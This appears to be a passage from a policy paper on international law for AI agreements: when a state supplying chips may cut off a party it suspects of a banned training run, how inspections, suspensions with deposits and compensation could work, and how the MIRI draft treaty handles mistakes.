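The threat of retaliation restrains a supplier state much more reliably than the prospect of paying compensation, because retaliation does not require a court. But it deters justified cutoffs as well as mistaken ones. A suspected state that controls an essential export could use this threat to protect a prohibited run. A small country with nothing to withhold would have no such protection, even if its run were lawful.

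Mistakes also make later cutoffs less likely to stop a real prohibited run. Tan warns that cloud restrictions could encourage foreign data centres to replace US chips with Chinese ones, and argues that Washington can use this leverage only once. That argument concerns general controls on Chinese customers, but a party to an AI agreement would have a similar reason to find another supplier after a false accusation. If each mistake led customers to move a tenth of their remaining computing elsewhere, the supplier state could cut off less than half of the original amount after seven mistakes.

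This is why a 1 percent threshold would be unworkable as a regular policy. A government that acted whenever the probability was just above that level should expect about 99 mistaken cutoffs for each justified one. Compensation would come to $9.9 billion, slightly less than the $10 billion benefit, but hardly any customer would keep relying on a supplier with that record. A government that expects only one such crisis, or believes that one missed run would be disastrous, has much less reason to care about its reputation.

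The calculation so far compares only acting and doing nothing, but the supplier state can also wait. On day 15, it could spend two days asking questions and taking measurements and still have 12 days to stop the run. If only the finished model would be dangerous, waiting would add little risk and could prevent a serious mistake. Acting at once is easier to justify if the half-trained model is already dangerous or the developer is about to move its saved files abroad.

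A shorter suspension also reduces the cost of a mistake. Stopping all 100,000 chips for 48 hours would remove 4.8 million chip-hours, worth about $13 million at $2.74 each. With a benefit of $300 million, the threshold would fall to about 4 percent. But a pause would bring that benefit only if inspectors could find out within the 48 hours what the machines were doing, or if the supplier state could extend the pause when the suspected state refused to let them in.

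## Rules an AI agreement could adopt instead

States negotiating an AI agreement can replace the general rules on countermeasures with their own. Under Article 55 of the ILC Articles, a special rule of international law prevails over the general rules to the extent that it covers the same matter. The parties could decide what counts as a breach, how a supplier state may respond to a suspected breach, and what it pays if the suspicion is false.

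### Replacing, narrowing or renouncing countermeasures

A special rule can be a complete system of enforcement or a single clause, such as one that excludes restitution. The parties could set the compensation for a mistaken cutoff and leave everything else to the general rules. They could also renounce countermeasures altogether. The International Law Commission gave the European Union treaties as an example of this, because they have their own system of enforcement.

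One of the EU cases the Commission cited closely resembles a chip cutoff. In the early 1990s, Britain refused to license exports of live sheep to Spain because it believed Spanish slaughterhouses were ignoring a European directive on stunning animals. It had no proof against the slaughterhouse that was to receive the shipment in this case. In Hedley Lomas (1996), the European Court of Justice held that a member state may not take unilateral measures against another member's breach, and that Britain could owe the exporter damages.

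Britain could instead have complained to the European Commission or sued Spain in a court whose jurisdiction every member accepts. The parties to an AI agreement would need similar remedies before they gave up countermeasures.

The wording of a special rule matters because a treaty does not displace the general rules merely by dealing with the same subject. According to the International Law Commission, a special rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or the parties intended one to exclude the other. In the Neumeister case, the European Court of Human Rights held that a specific right to compensation for unlawful detention did not replace a more general provision on compensation. If an AI agreement set up a complaints procedure without mentioning countermeasures, a supplier state could likewise argue that it had kept its right to take them.

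### Making a refused inspection the breach

An AI agreement could make it a breach for a government to turn inspectors away or leave chips undeclared, and could let suppliers suspend deliveries until the government complied. Either breach would be much easier to prove than the size of a training run.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains the best-known duty to admit inspectors on suspicion. Under *Article IX*, any party can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and that other party must admit the inspectors. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. An annex gives it up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them into the site, where they can normally stay for up to 84 hours. The whole process therefore takes up to eight and a half days. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons,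 but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

The convention also protects states from abusive requests. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping one requires three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. After an inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, considers charging it some of the costs.

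No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the sites. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the organisation that runs the convention has dealt with shortcomings through informal clarification, technical help and Council decisions that set specific targets. Those methods suit a government that wants to comply, but they would be too slow for one hiding a month-long training run.

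Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) adapted challenge inspections to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and their text is a later version of the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It. A suspected state would have 24 hours to open the site, during which foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Each party would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

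The draft's weak point is its requirement that an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres. The chemical weapons rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, is a much better model for an agreement between rivals.

The duty to declare chips avoids some of this difficulty. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Hardware of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. A government would also have less reason to object to declaring chips than to revealing how it uses them, because information about who owns computing power is less directly useful to competitors, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out.

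But someone has to find the undeclared chips first. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in about 29 days, so a site too small for satellites to detect reliably could carry out a banned run.

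Refusing access also does not prove that a training run exists. The government may be protecting military secrets, and a tribunal might have to decide whether offering limited access counted as a refusal. If the chips are already in the country, a run can continue while the supplier state withholds further deliveries.

### A short suspension with compensation

An AI agreement could borrow a rule from the law of the sea that lets a state act on suspicion but compensates those it wrongly suspects. A warship normally may not stop a foreign merchant ship on the high seas, but Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes an exception if there are reasonable grounds to suspect, for example, piracy or slave trading. The warship's crew may check the ship's papers and then search the ship if they are still suspicious. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify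 it, Article 110(3) entitles the ship to compensation for any loss or damage.

The boarding itself remains lawful. When the International Law Commission drafted an earlier version of this rule in 1956, it acknowledged that compensation was a severe penalty for a reasonable mistake, but thought it justified to prevent abuse.

An AI agreement could apply the same idea to rented machines or a shipment of chips:

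1. The supplier state sends the suspected state and the monitoring body a statement that names the data centre and sets out the evidence.
2. It suspends one job or one shipment for up to seven days and has the cloud company preserve all files.
3. Inspectors examine the site during that week.
4. Access resumes automatically unless the inspectors confirm a breach or the suspected state keeps them out.
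5. If the suspicion fails, the supplier state pays a fixed price for each lost chip-hour. It pays less if the developer's own conduct justified the suspicion.

Using 100,000 chips for seven days comes to 16.8 million chip-hours, which would rent for about $46 million at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour. Under this clause, the suspected state could respond to a mistaken suspension with countermeasures only if the supplier state refused to pay or continued the suspension past seven days. An honest mistake would therefore be less likely to start a series of retaliations.

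Trade law has a similar temporary measure for dumping, which means selling goods abroad below their normal value. A government investigating a complaint can impose a provisional duty after a preliminary finding that dumping is harming its industry. The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement normally limits this duty to four months but allows up to nine in some cases. If the final finding is negative, the government must refund importers' deposits.

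An AI agreement could copy the fixed end date and the deposit. The supplier state would pay the likely compensation into an account before the suspension began, so the suspected state would not have to win a lawsuit and then hope for payment. English courts use a similar safeguard when they freeze assets without warning the owner. The applicant normally has to promise to compensate the owner if the order proves unjustified, and sometimes has to provide security for that promise.

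Other features of anti-dumping law would not suit an AI agreement. A provisional duty cannot begin until 60 days after the investigation opens, twice the length of the training run in the worked case. The refund goes to importers and does not cover the exporter's lost sales.

A rich supplier state could treat a fixed price as a fee for delaying a competitor. A week's delay at a critical moment might be worth far more to that state than $46 million. The agreement could limit the number of suspensions each year, raise the price after every mistake and withdraw the right from any state that invented evidence. The parties would also have to match the suspension's length to the inspection timetable. If inspectors needed the full eight and a half days that the chemical weapons procedure allows, a seven-day suspension would end before they had finished.

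### Approval by a neutral body

The agreement could instead require a supplier state to get permission before it acts, as WTO members must before they retaliate. This would prevent many mistaken cutoffs, but WTO procedures are far too slow for a training run. Consultations normally last 60 days, and a panel then has about six months to report. An appeal, a period for compliance and a dispute over the amount of retaliation can follow. Brazil began its case against US cotton subsidies in 2002 and received permission to retaliate in 2009.

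WTO remedies also address future conduct rather than past conduct, and the International Law Commission noted that this is true of "compensation" in that system. If an AI agreement copied this rule, a state could finish a banned training run before the ruling and owe nothing for it.

The table applies several timetables to the 29-day run from the worked case, assuming the supplier state discovers the run on day 15 and starts the procedure at once.

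| Procedure | Time needed | When the result would come |
|---|---|---|
| WTO panel in an ordinary case | 60 days of consultations and about six months for the report | After about eight months |
| WTO panel in an urgent case | 20 days of consultations and about three months for the report | Around day 125 |
| Provisional anti-dumping duty | At least 60 days | Day 75 |
| Court order to release a detained ship (the Saiga case, 1997) | 21 days | Day 36 |
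| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Up to eight and a half days | Inspectors finish on day 24 |
| The draft by Scher and colleagues | Five days for a reply and one for access | Inspectors enter on day 21, if the Council agrees at once |

Guinea had detained the Saiga, an oil tanker registered in St Vincent and the Grenadines. St Vincent asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order the ship's release, and the tribunal's rules set short deadlines for such cases. The tribunal ruled within three weeks, but Guinea held the ship for almost three months more.

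A standing panel could decide disputes over suspected AI training quickly. At the Olympic Games, a special division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport aims to decide cases within 24 hours, which is possible because its arbitrators are already on site. Its questions are usually narrow, such as whether an athlete may compete. A panel on AI training would also need engineers on call and immediate access to computer logs.

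The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a party that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and the notes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that even five may be too long. Five days would be too long for a very large cluster, because the 100,000 chips in the worked case would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, long before the acknowledgment was due. The draft also sets no deadline for the Executive Council's decision, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

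An agreement could also let the monitoring body stop a run itself. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes that US and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each large permitted run, and that the monitoring body could pause it if the results were alarming. A neutral body would then decide whether to stop a run, and no supplier state would have to break a promise. But this power would cover only declared runs, and members of the Executive Council could veto the body's decisions.

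Asking for permission can also warn the developer, who might copy the model abroad before the panel rules. The panel could first hear only the supplier state, allow a 72-hour suspension, and then hear both sides. But if the panel deadlocked, the supplier state would have given up its right to act and received nothing in return. An emergency exception would solve that problem but revive the argument over what counts as urgent.

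### Supply only to verified parties

The parties could also avoid the need for an excuse by promising less. Each party would be entitled to chips and cloud access only while it held a valid certificate from inspectors. If the certificate lapsed, the supplier state could stop supplying them at once without breaching the agreement.

The Kimberley Process, which aims to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups off the market, has worked this way since 2003. Participating governments certify their rough diamonds and trade them only with one another. In 2004 they removed the Republic of Congo after a review mission found that it could not account for the diamonds it exported, and they readmitted it in 2007. WTO members granted the scheme a waiver because a ban on trade with outsiders could violate the GATT. An AI agreement might need a similar waiver, since it cannot take away the rights of WTO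 members that have not joined.

Nuclear exports show why the condition has to be part of the original promise. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power plant for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that made exports depend on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. India refused the inspections and regarded the new condition as a violation of the 1963 agreement. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, so the United States lost the sale and its leverage.

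How quickly this design works depends on how long certificates last. If inspectors renewed them every 30 days, a developer could complete the 29-day run under a single certificate. Weekly renewal would end supply within seven days after inspectors lost confidence, but it would require about four times as many reviews.

Some proposals would build the condition into the hardware so that it also applies to chips that have already arrived. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or use chips that need regular approval from several countries. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms, such as on-chip metering, that are not yet reliable enough for governance. Scher and colleagues also expect current technology to have security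 flaws, so they would keep inspectors on site or keep the chips switched off until it improves.

Conditional supply gives great power to whoever issues the certificates. If the supplier state issues them, it can cut off an innocent party on a weak suspicion and owe nothing, which is the opposite of the own-risk rule. An independent issuer would reduce the risk of abuse, but the buyer would still lose out when its compliance was in doubt. The MIRI draft already takes a similar approach, requiring a facility to power off its chips when the monitoring body cannot get enough assurance about how they are used, even if nobody has shown a violation.

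Buyers would therefore have less reason to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes trade and benefit sharing as the most promising incentives for membership, and a supply that can end at any moment is worth less than a firmly promised one. Staying outside could still be worse, since the notes on *If Anyone Builds It* suggest that non-parties might lose cloud access as well as chips. But this threat works only while buyers have no other supplier, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging chip industry.

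### What published proposals provide for mistakes

Most research on AI agreements focuses on detecting violations. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found challenge inspections in six, switches to disable chips in four and export controls on AI chips in three. Their comparison left out rules for settling disputes and penalising violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also treats enforcement as outside its scope.

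Article XII of the MIRI draft is unusually explicit about what states may do on suspicion. It allows "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing artificial superintelligence or imminently intends to. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and a state should use them only as a last resort. The state must publish a statement naming its target and the conditions under which it will stop.

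Another clause makes the accusation easier to prove. Article II, in the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes that any unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. A state would therefore have to prove that the run took place, but not that the developer intended to build superintelligence.

The draft partly provides for mistakes. Parties can complain about the misuse of Protective Actions, and the Executive Council reviews every action. If it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions or impose restrictions on the state that acted. But these articles do not require compensation. The draft also forbids parties to retaliate against measured actions that meet its conditions. A state that reasonably relied on false evidence might therefore have acted lawfully, and its innocent target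 could neither retaliate nor recover its losses. A sentence modelled on Article 110(3) of the law of the sea convention would require compensation in such cases.

It is unclear whether these provisions would cover a chip cutoff. Scher and colleagues list trade restrictions among the steps that should normally come before Protective Actions, which suggests that the public statement and the Council's review would not apply to them. If so, a supplier state that broke its promise of chips would still have to justify this under the general law of countermeasures, including its rule on mistakes. But MIRI includes trade restrictions among the actions that Article XII authorises. The parties would have to settle this before relying on the text.

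The clause on military action has a more basic problem, because under Article 55 states cannot agree to consequences that would authorise violations of peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty can override. The ban on aggression is one of these norms, so the parties' agreement not to regard a strike as aggression would not be enough to make the strike lawful. The agreement also could not bind a state outside the treaty.

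### The case for keeping the general rules

The general rules already exist and need no inspectors, panel or fund, while the designs above depend on institutions that governments would have to create, pay for and protect from deadlock. The WTO's inactive Appellate Body shows that a single large member can disable even a well-established system. In 2006 a study group of the International Law Commission concluded that the general law applies again when a special regime fails, so negotiators could not ignore it.

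The general rules also leave the risk of error with the state that chose to act. A clause that lets a supplier state suspend access on "credible evidence" moves some of that risk to the suspected state, which may have had no say in the decision. Powerful suppliers would have the most influence in negotiating such a clause. A small country that depends on foreign chips might prefer a strict rule that it can seldom enforce to a lenient one that lets a supplier cut off its access.

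Another advantage is flexibility. Negotiators who listed every permitted response in 2026 might leave out a method of training, or a way of stopping it, that became important two years later. The duties to respond proportionately and to stop when the other side complies apply regardless of the technology.

The parties could keep these advantages and still add rules of their own. Special rules replace the general ones only on the points they cover, so the agreement could include a duty to admit inspectors within 24 hours and a seven-day suspension backed by a deposit. The general rules would still govern any longer or broader cutoff, including who pays if there was no breach.
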